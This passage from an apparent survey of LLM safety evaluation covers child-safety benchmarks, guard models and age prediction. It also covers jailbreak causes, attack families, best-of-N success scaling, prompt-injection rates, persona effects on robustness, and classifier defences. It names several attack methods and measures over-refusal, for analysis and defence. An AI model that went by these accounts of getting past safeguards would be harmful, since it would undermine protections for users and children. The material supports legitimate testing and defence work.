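A model judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the answers from 1 to 5 for safe content, suitability for the age group, emotional support, moral guidance and boundaries. With no cue, the models averaged between 2.74 and 3.31. Implicit cues raised scores by 0.89 points on average, and stating the age explicitly raised them by 1.67. With the age stated, every model scored above 3.8, and the best, Qwen-3.6-27B, scored 4.98.

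The models scored 0.78 points lower with implicit cues that the user was a child than with an explicit age, so they made only partial use of the implicit cues. This difference is more informative than the low scores without a cue, which don't show that the models did anything wrong, since an adult asking the same question would want an adult answer.

Some failures would be serious at any age. Without cues, 83.8% of the responses about self-harm were refusals without adequate guidance. Arif and colleagues also examined 65 responses to questions in which a parent or relative might be causing harm. About a quarter told the child, without qualification, to talk to a parent or relative, and only 30.8% explicitly suggested talking to an adult who wasn't involved.

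The researchers also simulated 100 conversations in which another model played a child and asked follow-up questions. Over five turns, answers tended to get worse. The steepest declines were in Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen-3-8B, so a larger model wasn't always more stable. The main causes were more generic refusals and less emotional support, not more harmful content. Telling the model the child's age raised the scores but didn't significantly slow the decline. Arif and colleagues also report losses of up to 0.959 points, using

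peak drop = Q₁ − min(Q₂, Q₃, Q₄, Q₅),

where Q₁ to Q₅ are the quality scores of the five answers. This measure exaggerates the loss, because the lowest of four varying scores will usually be below the first even if quality isn't declining. The average trend across turns is more reliable.

When the researchers translated the questions without cues, scores were significantly lower in Urdu than in English, Mandarin or Hindi. Scores dropped most for smaller models, while several stronger models did at least as well as in English. One judge model gave all of these scores, and it was stricter on average than the six other models the researchers considered. A child psychologist reviewed the questions and criteria, but nobody calibrated the scores against expert ratings.

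### Failure rates of frontier models

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested seven frontier models on 500 prompts about risks to children. A response failed if it made the risk more likely to turn into harm. Claude Fable 5 failed on 2.3% of prompts and GPT-5.4 on 58.0%, while Grok 4.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2 each failed on more than 30%. GPT-5.5 failed much less often than GPT-5.4.

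These totals are a poor guide to how a model treats a child who is using it. In eight of the twelve categories, the user is someone trying to exploit a child. The other four cover children who become attached to the AI as if it were a person, depend on it emotionally, use it as a therapist or have a serious mental illness. Claude Fable 5 failed on 26% of the prompts about replacing a therapist and 17% of those about emotional dependency. GPT-5.5 failed on 56% of the prompts about attachment and 44% of those about dependency. If all twelve categories had the same number of prompts, Claude Fable 5's published category results would give an overall failure rate of at least 5.6%. Its reported total is lower, so the categories where it did worst must be small.

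CAREBench doesn't measure over-refusal. A system that answered every prompt with "Sorry, I cannot help with that request" would pass 99.9% of the time. This reply is inadequate for a child who talks about suicide, and KIDBench would count it as a failure. A model for children therefore needs both kinds of test.

Three models judge the responses, and Claude Opus 4.6, which is also one of the models tested, has 70% of the weight. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues chose the weights to match human labels, and the panel agreed with parents about as well as parents agreed with each other. Any bias Claude Opus 4.6 has towards its own responses is unlikely to explain the difference between 2.3% and 58.0%, but it could affect a close comparison.

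### Guard models that miss risks to young people

Guard models might catch what the main model misses, but developers have built most of them to detect overt harm such as threats and explicit content. For *YouthSafe* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 15 people aged 13 to 21 shared 344 of their chatbot conversations. The researchers divided these into short exchanges, added synthetic ones and labelled the risks. They trained a guard model, also called YouthSafe, and compared it with five others on 2,921 exchanges. The right-hand column of the table is calculated from the published precision and recall.

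| Guard | Risky exchanges flagged | Safe exchanges wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation API | 4.6% | 1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8.3% | 1% |
| Perspective API | 23.0% | 17% |
| WildGuard | 44.0% | 10% |
| Aegis | 66.3% | 23% |
| YouthSafe | 88.7% | 21% |

The existing guards missed between 57% and 100% of exchanges that could harm a young person's learning or social development. This is partly because the researchers define risk broadly. Their list includes a chatbot giving relationship advice, for example, which general guards aren't designed to flag.

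YouthSafe flagged far more risky exchanges than Aegis, with about the same rate of false alarms. But only 23% of exchanges in the real conversations were risky, and at that share, the error rates in the table mean that about 44% of YouthSafe's alarms would be false. It might also do worse on new users, because its training and test data came from the same small pool of participants and the same synthetic-data generator.

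### Protections based on age

If a product is only for children, the developer can put their age in the system prompt. In KIDBench, one sentence brought Qwen-3.6-27B close to a perfect score. A specially trained model may do better. Arif and colleagues trained KIDLlama, based on Llama-3.1-8B, on 22,097 answers that had received full marks from their judge. Three people compared its answers with Qwen's on 90 questions and preferred KIDLlama's in 60% of their judgements and Qwen's in 36%. An adult using such a model would get simplified answers and advice to talk to a trusted grown-up, so it doesn't suit a general product unless the system knows who is asking.

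According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI adds age prediction to ChatGPT to strengthen teen safety* (2026), ChatGPT estimates a user's age from the age of the account, the times when the person is active, usage patterns and any stated age. If the user seems to be under 18, it restricts content such as violent role play, depictions of self-harm and unhealthy dieting. When it is uncertain, it applies the safer version. In August 2026, OpenAI began enrolling users it identifies as minors in ChatGPT for Teens, which also avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that it has feelings (Constantin, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

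Knowing the user's age doesn't guarantee that the safeguards work. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes tests by the Youth AI Safety Institute of Common Sense Media, a US organisation that advises families on media. A tester posing as a 13-year-old, on an account linked to a parent, talked about self-harm for 15 minutes, and the parent received no alert. Longer conversations about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder, lasting up to an hour, also triggered no alerts. Fowler says some other guardrails worked. He is part of the institute and wants OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it fixes the problems, but the reported failure to send alerts is specific enough for others to check.

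Age prediction also misclassifies both minors and adults. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are under 18, and the system identifies 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of adults. It would put 90 minors and 45 adults in the teen version and leave 10 minors in the adult one. A lower threshold would catch more minors but also flag more adults. In uncertain cases, OpenAI accepts wrongly flagging more adults to miss fewer minors, which seems right if adults can easily correct the error.

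Correcting a wrong age prediction means giving up some privacy. Adults can verify their age with a selfie through the identity-checking company Persona, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT*. Prediction avoids asking everyone for a selfie, but it requires analysing the behaviour of all users, including adults who never have a problem. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* objects that this accumulates ever more data, which can also help improve the model. However, knowing users' ages can reduce paternalism towards adults. The Decoder reports that OpenAI introduced prediction after announcing that adults would get access to some previously restricted content.

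Age is also a crude measure of vulnerability. A restriction on dieting content might protect Aisha at 17, but it would end when she turned 18, even if her risk of relapse stayed the same.

### Asking adults and reasoning about their circumstances

For adults, one option is to make the model reason about the user before it answers. When In and colleagues tried this on 15 of the models they tested, each model first wrote guidelines on what could endanger the person in the profile, then used them to answer the request. The average safety score rose from 21.3% to 28.0%, while helpfulness fell from 79.8% to 77.9%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved on both, with safety rising from 63.8% to 83.5% and helpfulness from 69.5% to 74.6%. Four models became less safe, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, which fell from 46.2% to 39.7%. Many current models already reason before answering, so they might gain less.

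This method needs a profile, which creates a privacy risk. The profile may also be wrong or out of date, and stored memories can make a harmful request look legitimate, as discussed in the previous section. If the model reasons only about dangers, it may become too cautious with anyone who has disclosed an illness.

A clarifying question needs much less information. Before giving a diet plan, the assistant could ask whether the person has ever had an eating disorder or has a condition that affects their weight. The answer to James invited him to share details of his debts, but only after giving the advice. There is little direct evidence on how well such questions work. *HelpBench* (2026), a test of advice on privacy, safety and security, reports that one in ten responses contained potentially problematic advice, often because they took too little account of context. It doesn't settle when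 a model should ask questions and when it should give a full answer at once. The experiment with five added facts suggests that users' replies would help, although people can hide the truth and too many questions would be tiresome.

For competent adults, asking still seems the best default when the risk is serious and depends on a fact the person probably knows. They can decide what to reveal, and the system needn't store the reply. If they prefer not to answer, the assistant can put the warning before the instructions and say who shouldn't follow them. A disclosed condition shouldn't lead to an automatic refusal. Someone with a history of anorexia may have a medical reason to lose weight, and the assistant can discuss how to do it under a doctor's supervision without giving them the standard plan.

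## Testing safety under adversarial prompts

Unlike most of the people discussed in the previous three sections, an attacker wants to defeat a model's safeguards and can keep changing the prompt until the model gives a harmful answer. Knowing which weaknesses jailbreaks exploit helps when planning a test against attackers.

### Two causes of jailbreaks

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why jailbreaks succeed. One is that training objectives can conflict. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe. These objectives are usually compatible, but an attacker can write a prompt in which a refusal would break a harmless-looking instruction or be a very improbable continuation. Making the model larger doesn't remove this conflict, because safety training usually rewards the model for staying close to how it behaved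 before that training.

The other cause is limited coverage, which Wei and colleagues call mismatched generalisation. Safety training uses far fewer and far less varied examples than the training before it. A model can therefore understand some inputs that safety training never covered, such as text in low-resource languages, and may follow harmful instructions in them. Greater capability can make this worse. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to only 3% of requests written in a particular text encoding, mainly because it couldn't read them. GPT-4 could read them, and gave harmful answers to 34%.

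The main attack families fit these causes roughly as follows:

- Role-play, fictional settings, claims of a legitimate purpose and instructions that discourage refusal exploit competing aims.
- Encodings, unusual spelling, rare languages and unusual output formats exploit limited coverage.
- Combined attacks exploit both.

Wei and colleagues tested these ideas on 32 harmful requests adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. When asked plainly, GPT-4 answered one of them and Claude v1.3 answered none. The most successful combined attacks worked on 94% of the requests with GPT-4 and 84% with Claude. Reversing the instructions in one attack based on competing aims cut its success rate on GPT-4 from 25% to zero, so the attack's success depended on the conflict between aims and not just on the extra text.

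Both models are obsolete, and the researchers couldn't inspect how the companies had trained them. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two causes a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for particular failures are poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on the idea of limited coverage and proposes that attacks a model resists separately may succeed when combined.

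Testers can use the two causes to check that a test covers enough kinds of attack. Claude v1.3 resisted almost all the role-play attacks, so a test with only those attacks would have made it look very safe. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one of 28 attacks succeeded against it.

### Stating a threat model

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can do and what counts as success. The table lists what a threat model should cover, with the choices Maple and colleagues made for the MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 (October 2026). MLCommons is a consortium that develops shared tests for AI systems.

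| Question | Possible answers | MLCommons v1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What can the attacker see? | Only responses (black box), also word probabilities (grey box), or the weights (white box) | Only responses |
| How many attempts? | One, a fixed number, or as many as the attacker can afford | One response to each prepared prompt, with no adapting |
| How many turns? | A single prompt or a conversation | A single prompt |
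| Which channels? | Text only, or also images and tools | Text only |
| What counts as success? | No refusal, a relevant answer, or a harmful answer | An answer that treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable or gives usable help with it |

The number of attempts can change which attack looks stronger. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on Vicuna, a small open model. An attack that repeatedly rewords the request succeeded on 64% of requests, while one that uses fictional scenarios succeeded on 32%. But the rewording attack could generate up to 25 responses per request, and the fictional attack could generate only one. When both were limited to five, the fictional attack succeeded on 66% of requests and the rewording attack on 16%. The rewording attack was also reduced from five starting points to one, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole reversal. Nguyen and colleagues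 recommend giving requests without a jailbreak as many attempts as the attack gets, to separate the effect of the jailbreak from the effect of asking again.

The success of an attack also depends on which tools the model can use, so a result from one setting is weak evidence about another. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. In the developer's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, the success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. With extra safeguards, the rate within 200 attempts was 57.1%.

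The threat model should also include a rule for combining repeated attempts. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, distinguish between counting a request as broken if any attempt succeeds and counting it only if all do. With five independent attempts that each succeed half the time, the request has a 97% chance of counting as broken under the first rule and a 3% chance under the second. Counting any success is the better measure of risk, since an attacker usually needs only one harmful answer. Requiring every attempt to succeed measures how reliable the attack is.

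### The MLCommons results

Maple and colleagues chose their requests from about 12,000 public prompts. They kept those that at least two of 12 models had answered unsafely, then, for each of eleven hazards, took the 75 that the most models had answered safely. Two reviewers picked 24 of each 75, giving 264 in total. The baseline result therefore doesn't estimate how often the systems answer harmful requests in general. Developers may also have trained on the public prompts, which would make the systems look safer at baseline.

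The researchers sent each request to eight open-weight systems, both unaltered and modified by known jailbreak attacks. They implemented twelve attacks but left one out of the results because the judge couldn't assess it properly. Across the other eleven, the unsafe-response rate rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. They call this difference of 7.57 percentage points the resilience gap. An earlier version of the benchmark reported a gap of 19.8 points, but it used different systems, requests, attacks and judges, so the lower figure isn't evidence that models have become safer.

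The gap also varied widely between systems. It averaged about 21 points for the three smaller ones, which have up to 31 billion parameters. If the overall average weights all eight systems equally, the average for the five larger ones must have been close to zero.

Three systems are too few to show that size is the cause, and the result for one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, may be biased. Maple and colleagues also used that model to generate prompts for one attack and to help choose the settings for all the attacks. They calculate that removing the attack that used Qwen's prompts could lower Qwen's unsafe-response rate by at most a tenth of its safe-response rate, so a rate of 30% could fall no lower than 23%. The calculation doesn't account for any bias from using Qwen to help choose the other attacks' settings.

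The results by hazard show that a low baseline rate is no guarantee of safety under attack.

| Hazard | Resilience gap (points) | Unsafe, plain | Unsafe, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 15.11 | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 14.20 | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Non-violent crimes | 11.59 | 8.85% | 20.45% |
| Sex-related crimes | 9.58 | 7.29% | 16.87% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 9.57 | 5.21% | 14.78% |
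| Intellectual property | 8.60 | 14.06% | 22.66% |
| Defamation | 8.29 | 11.46% | 19.74% |
| Hate | 4.08 | 17.71% | 21.79% |
| Privacy | 2.89 | 17.71% | 20.60% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 1.99 | 14.06% | 16.05% |
| Sexual content | −2.64 | 20.31% | 17.67% |

Maple and colleagues suggest that attacks have the most refusal behaviour to bypass on the hazards that systems refuse most often when asked plainly. That is plausible, although chance probably exaggerates the pattern. Each baseline rate comes from 192 responses (24 requests to each of eight systems), and only three of the responses on violent crimes were unsafe. The rise to 16.67% for violent crimes is far too large to be due to chance, but the small drop for sexual content could easily be.

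Role-play and template attacks had the highest unsafe-response rate, at 35.7%, followed by attacks that wrap the request in a structured format, at 32.8%. Encodings, direct instructions to override the safeguards and small changes to the text had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%, not far above the overall baseline. Some systems may have responded safely to encoded requests because they failed to decode them, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did, rather than because they recognised the requests as harmful.

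### Why three larger systems looked safer under attack

Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe responses to the attacks than to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues couldn't separate several possible explanations:

- The system couldn't decode or follow the altered request, so its answer was harmless.
- The system gave a harmful answer in a disguised form that the judge didn't understand.
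- The system recognised the form of a jailbreak and refused, whatever the request inside it.
- The system recognised the harmful request despite the disguise.

Only the last of these is the kind of robustness a developer would want. Refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak protects against known attacks, but it may fail against unfamiliar ones and block harmless requests that look similar. Claude v1.3 seems to have behaved this way in 2023, because it refused even a harmless request that Wei and colleagues had put inside a role-play attack.

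A tester can distinguish some of these explanations by altering harmless requests in the same way. If the system gives confused answers, it probably can't decode the requests. If it refuses, it is probably reacting to their form. If it answers them normally while refusing the harmful ones, it has probably recognised the harm. People who can decode the answers to the harmful requests then need to read a sample of them to find what the judge missed.

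### Judge errors and withheld details

The benchmark's judge passed 16.4% of the responses that people had labelled unsafe and flagged 37.9% of those labelled safe. These error rates can't apply unchanged to the benchmark itself, where the judge flagged only 18.65% of responses. At those error rates, it would have flagged at least 37.9%, however many were actually safe. The labelled set must have been harder to judge. It had 859 responses to only 15 requests, and it included none from two of the attacks that the researchers added later.

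The true error rates are therefore unknown, so we don't know how much to correct the results. If the judge wrongly flagged safe responses four percentage points more often under attack than at baseline, that alone would produce about half of the resilience gap. The ranking of attack families is also uncertain, because Maple and colleagues found that responses written as stories or in unusual formats are harder to judge.

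The human labels also have limits, because a single person labelled all but 40 of the responses. Nine people labelled those 40 and agreed well on the final verdict, with a reliability of 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Maple and colleagues publish the method, the scoring rules and the pooled results. They withhold the names of the specific attacks, the altered prompts, the code and the details of the judge, which authorised auditors can examine. Withholding them makes the material harder to misuse and to train on. Since nobody can take back a published result, the team based each decision about what to publish on the worst realistic harm.

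They also withhold each system's results for individual hazards, because they can't yet give margins of error that include the judge's mistakes. Someone choosing between two of the systems for a mental health service, for example, would have to test separately how each responds to attacks involving self-harm. The restrictions still seem reasonable, because a precise-looking ranking based on 24 requests and an unreliable judge could mislead that person.

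### What a persistent attacker can achieve

The 18.65% success rate is an average over eleven attacks, but an attacker can try all eleven on the same request. If the attacks succeeded independently, at least one would work about 90% of the time. The actual figure could be much lower if the attacks all fail on the same requests. Maple and colleagues don't report it, and readers can't calculate it from the average alone.

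The benchmark is also limited to known, single-turn attacks, whose settings the researchers chose using three older models. A determined attacker could tune an attack to the target, continue over several turns or invent a new method, so the risk could be higher than the benchmark's average suggests. The next section covers attacks designed for a particular defence.

Repeating the same attack makes it more likely to succeed at least once. By the formula in the first section, an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

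Real attempts are not independent, partly because some requests are much harder to defend against than others. If an attack always works on one request in 100 and never on the other 99, its average success rate is again 1%, but after 100 attempts at each request it has still succeeded on only 1% of them. Similar prompts also tend to fail together, and the provider may block someone who keeps trying. But an attacker who learns from each reply can make later attempts more likely to succeed, which could raise the total above 63%.

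According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong prompt injections against the model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Treating the attempts as independent, each with a 4.7% chance of success, would have overestimated the later rates, giving about 38% with ten and 99% with 100.

Newer models can do much better, although results from different tests aren't directly comparable. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes attack success rates against Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate within 15 attempts was 20.0%.

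Testing thousands of attempts on every request is expensive. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate the result from a smaller number. If Sₙ is the share of requests broken within n attempts, their estimate for a larger number N is

S_N ≈ 1 − (1 − Sₙ) × (n / N)^α.

α depends on how success rates vary between requests, and a larger α means that the share of unbroken requests shrinks faster as attempts increase. (Feng and colleagues say the opposite in one place, which contradicts their formula.) For example, if an attack has broken 60% of requests after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the estimate for 1,000 attempts is 80%.

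The researchers tested the method with three attacks on GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, using 159 harmful requests. Its estimates for 1,000 attempts, based on 100 attempts per request, were off by 1.66 points on average. A simpler method, which applies the independence formula to each request's observed success rate, was off by 12.04 points. It treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as permanently safe, even though one of the next 900 attempts might succeed.

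Randomly changing letters and capitalisation got past GPT-4.1-mini's safeguards on 92.6% of requests within 1,000 attempts. Some of these successes may be false positives, which accumulate with more attempts. For the same attack on Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate was 97.6% according to one judge and 88.0% according to another. The method assumes that each request's chance of success stays fixed, so it can't predict how well an attacker who learns from earlier attempts will do.

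### How the system prompt affects robustness

Companies usually give a model a role or a tone in its system prompt, while many jailbreak tests use a default prompt or none. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference affects how well models resist jailbreaks. They used five system prompts, each describing a personality trait, to vary the model's "operational state", which is their term for the condition created by earlier instructions and conversation. They ran three attacks on seven open models with 50 harmful requests, keeping the attack prompts the same throughout.

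The largest increase in attack success was for Llama-2-7B, where one attack succeeded on 2% of requests with the default prompt and 58% when the system prompt described a conscientious personality. Some personality prompts lowered the success rate. For example, a different attack on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54% to 2% under one of them. Without a jailbreak, no harmful request succeeded under any of the prompts, so an ordinary safety test would have missed these differences.

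Park and colleagues report that at least one personality made the model less safe in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, but the size of the effect varied. For Vicuna and Mistral under one attack, only one more request out of 50 succeeded, because the attack already worked on at least 96% of requests with the default prompt.

Everyday roles had large effects too. With Llama-2-13B, an attack that succeeded on 14% of requests by default succeeded on 64% when the model had the role of a philosophy tutor and 4% when it was a performance engineer. A low success rate under one attack does not show that a role is safe, because effects can differ between attacks. The conscientious personality raised one attack's success rate on Llama-2-7B by 56 points but had no effect on another's. The wording of a personality description also mattered. For Llama-2-13B, the original description of an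 agreeable personality lowered the success rate from 14% to 6%, but ten paraphrases of it averaged 18.4%.

The models' activations offer a partial explanation. Park and colleagues found a direction in Llama-2-13B's activations that separated successful from failed attacks, and attacks succeeded more often in states with higher average scores along it. They didn't test whether changing the activations changed the success rate, so the result doesn't establish that the direction causes attacks to succeed.

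All seven models are small and old by current standards. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that the safety instructions in its chat service's system prompt improved how Claude Opus 5, a frontier model, handled harmful requests in both single prompts and longer conversations. Those instructions were written to improve safety, so the result doesn't show whether an ordinary role would make the model less safe.

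Testing the system prompt that will be used takes little work, and a tester can add a few other ordinary ones to see how much the result varies. Park and colleagues propose summarising this variation in one number, based on the standard deviation of the attack success rates, but that number treats improvements and losses alike. Vicuna scores as very stable because attacks nearly always succeed, and Llama-3.1-8B scores as unstable partly because some personalities made it much safer. Someone deciding whether the system is safe enough would find it more useful to see the highest success rate in any tested state next to the rate for the deployed prompt.

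## Defending against adversarial prompts

Most large providers combine several defences, because one may stop a prompt that gets past another. The defences use different information, so they miss different attacks.

| Defence | Information it uses | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | The current conversation | Over-refusal | Kinds of prompt that training didn't cover |
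| Reasoning about a written policy | The conversation and the rules | Slower, longer answers | The model notices the trick and answers anyway |
| Classifiers on prompts and responses | The text | Extra computing for every exchange | Disguised text |
| Probes on internal activations | The numbers the model computes while it answers | Very little computing, but requires access to the model's internals | False alarms on harmless technical questions |
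| Account monitoring | Many conversations from one account | Staff time and users' privacy | Attackers who switch accounts or succeed before anyone looks |

Safety training requires no extra computation when the model answers, but it doesn't remove the two weaknesses described in the previous section, conflicting aims and limited coverage. Making a model more capable doesn't reliably fix them either. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attacks in a public competition. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

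Developers can also train a model to reason about a written policy before it answers. The model works out in a draft which rule applies to the request, then writes its reply. A rule can cover wording that no training example contained, so this method should help most where ordinary safety training has gaps. OpenAI says in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that reasoning helps its models follow its policies and resist attempts to bypass them. AISI lists OpenAI's version, called Deliberative Alignment, among the measures that came before a large improvement in safeguards against biological misuse. Companies added better monitoring and faster repairs in the same period, so the improvement can't be credited to reasoning alone. Lee and colleagues found that a model can recognise a jailbreak in its reasoning and still answer.

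Account monitoring can catch someone who tries forty versions of a request in one evening, a pattern that a check on a single exchange would miss. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that the company considers higher risk. A wrongly flagged account may get worse service for weeks, not just for one exchange as with a classifier's mistake.

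### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for its classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the "constitution" is a list of rules about which content is allowed. For example, it permits recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Anthropic used Claude to generate many allowed and disallowed prompts and responses from these rules, then translated some into other languages and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks. It trained two classifiers on this data, one for prompts and one for responses. If a new kind of attack appears, the developers can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain.

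In over 3,000 hours of trying to get past a prototype of Anthropic's classifiers, none of 183 people found a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless questions and needed too much computing to be practical. Anthropic then tested an improved version with 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers increased the computing needed by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic reports that the increase in refusals was not statistically significant, but a sample this small can't rule out a real increase.

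The 4.4% figure comes from a fixed set of prompts, and people who could keep trying had more success. In February 2025, Anthropic put a protected version of Claude online and invited the public to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the next two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. By then, the 339 participants who had passed at least one question had together spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge.

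The challenge's conditions favoured the attackers. They learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions to learn whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged during the challenge. In normal service, it could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered the classifiers and fix any weaknesses it found.

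### Judging the response in context

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) traced many later failures to checking prompts and responses separately. Attackers could split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, or get the model to disguise its answer. An answer full of code words can look harmless until it is read alongside the prompt that defined them.

The researchers therefore built an exchange classifier. It scores the prompt first, then keeps scoring the response as the model writes it, taking the prompt into account. The exchange classifier took about 50% more computing than the first-generation classifiers. To reduce this, they added a check that needs less computing, ran it on all exchanges, and sent only the suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first check because it only passes exchanges on and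 doesn't refuse them.

In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's activations. For each token (a word or part of a word) at position t, it estimates the probability of harm as

pₜ = σ(W · ψₜ + b).

Here ψₜ is the list of activations from all the model's layers, W and b are numbers learned from labelled exchanges, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

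Training the probe is difficult because the labels apply to whole exchanges, and a harmful exchange can begin with several harmless sentences that the probe shouldn't learn to flag. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word couldn't trigger an alarm, and gave the most weight in training to the places where the average was highest. Of the versions they compared, the one without either step had the highest attack success rate.

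If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange. The system then calculates

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score,

using both scores before their conversion to probabilities, and refuses if the result is too high. The two scores work well together because their errors overlap less than those of two text classifiers. In the experiments behind this design, the researchers tuned the weights on the same data they used to measure success, which could flatter the combination. Equal weights did almost as well, however, so the effect is probably small.

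The researchers ran the final system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic for a month starting in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of all traffic to the second check, and the complete system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal.

### What 1,700 hours of red-teaming found

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack four versions of the system with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if they scored the answers to more than five of the questions as at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

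| System | Computing cost, first generation = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is that the classifiers need less compute. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the final version would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system.

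Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover, and no universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions at the required level of detail. This is a good result, but the evidence that the final version is more robust than the first comes from very few successful attacks. If both versions were equally vulnerable per attempt, results at least this favourable to the final version would still occur by chance about 15% of the time. The target questions and rewards also changed between some of the tests.

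A bounty programme can miss jailbreaks that stronger attackers would find. The programme also produced no universal jailbreak for the version with two text classifiers, but experts working outside it found some using automated tools and substantial effort.

The fall in refusals is also smaller than the 87% Anthropic reports. That 87% is the drop from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the 2025 sample of 5,000 conversations. In the newer comparison, the first-generation system refused 0.073% of real traffic, so the drop was about a third. Both intermediate versions refused less than the final one.

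### Who bears the false refusals

A system that refuses 0.05% of ten million harmless exchanges wrongly withholds help in 5,000 of them. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as a rate for harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues measured it on all traffic. Some of the refused exchanges were probably harmful, so the actual rate of false refusals may be lower.

The total doesn't show which users are affected. Suppose 1% of the ten million exchanges come from people who work with dangerous chemicals or diseases, and these people receive half of the 5,000 refusals. Their refusal rate is then 2.5% (2,500 out of 100,000), compared with about 0.025% for everyone else. A toxicologist who asks forty work questions a week would get about one wrong refusal a week, even though the system's average rate is 1 in 2,000.

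The numbers are invented, but refusals probably do concentrate this way. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's safety classifiers used to trigger on 42% of the FrontierBench benchmark. For Claude Opus 5 the figure was 5%, with little change in robustness, while the classifiers on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never triggered there. Even 5% is a hundred times 0.05%, though the classifiers and tasks differ.

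OpenAI accepted a similar drawback when it released GPT-6 Astra. It warned that the safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately wanted and could interrupt legitimate work, including work that doesn't appear related to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may be able to review a paused action and continue, but in the API the task stops. Testers therefore need to include harmless requests from the professions and user groups most likely to trigger the safeguards, and report the refusal rates for these requests separately from the average. For long tasks, the share of tasks that the safeguards interrupt is more informative than the share of single messages they refuse.

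### Adaptive evaluation

If a defence blocks all 1,000 published jailbreaks in a test, that is weak evidence that it will stop a new attacker. People wrote those jailbreaks to defeat older systems, and the developer may have trained the defence on the same prompts. A new attacker can study how the defence responds and change whatever triggers it.

In an adaptive evaluation, testers design their attacks for the specific defence they are testing. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences this way in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They bypassed most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

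A useful adaptive test has a few requirements:

- The attackers know how the defence works, since a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the details leak.
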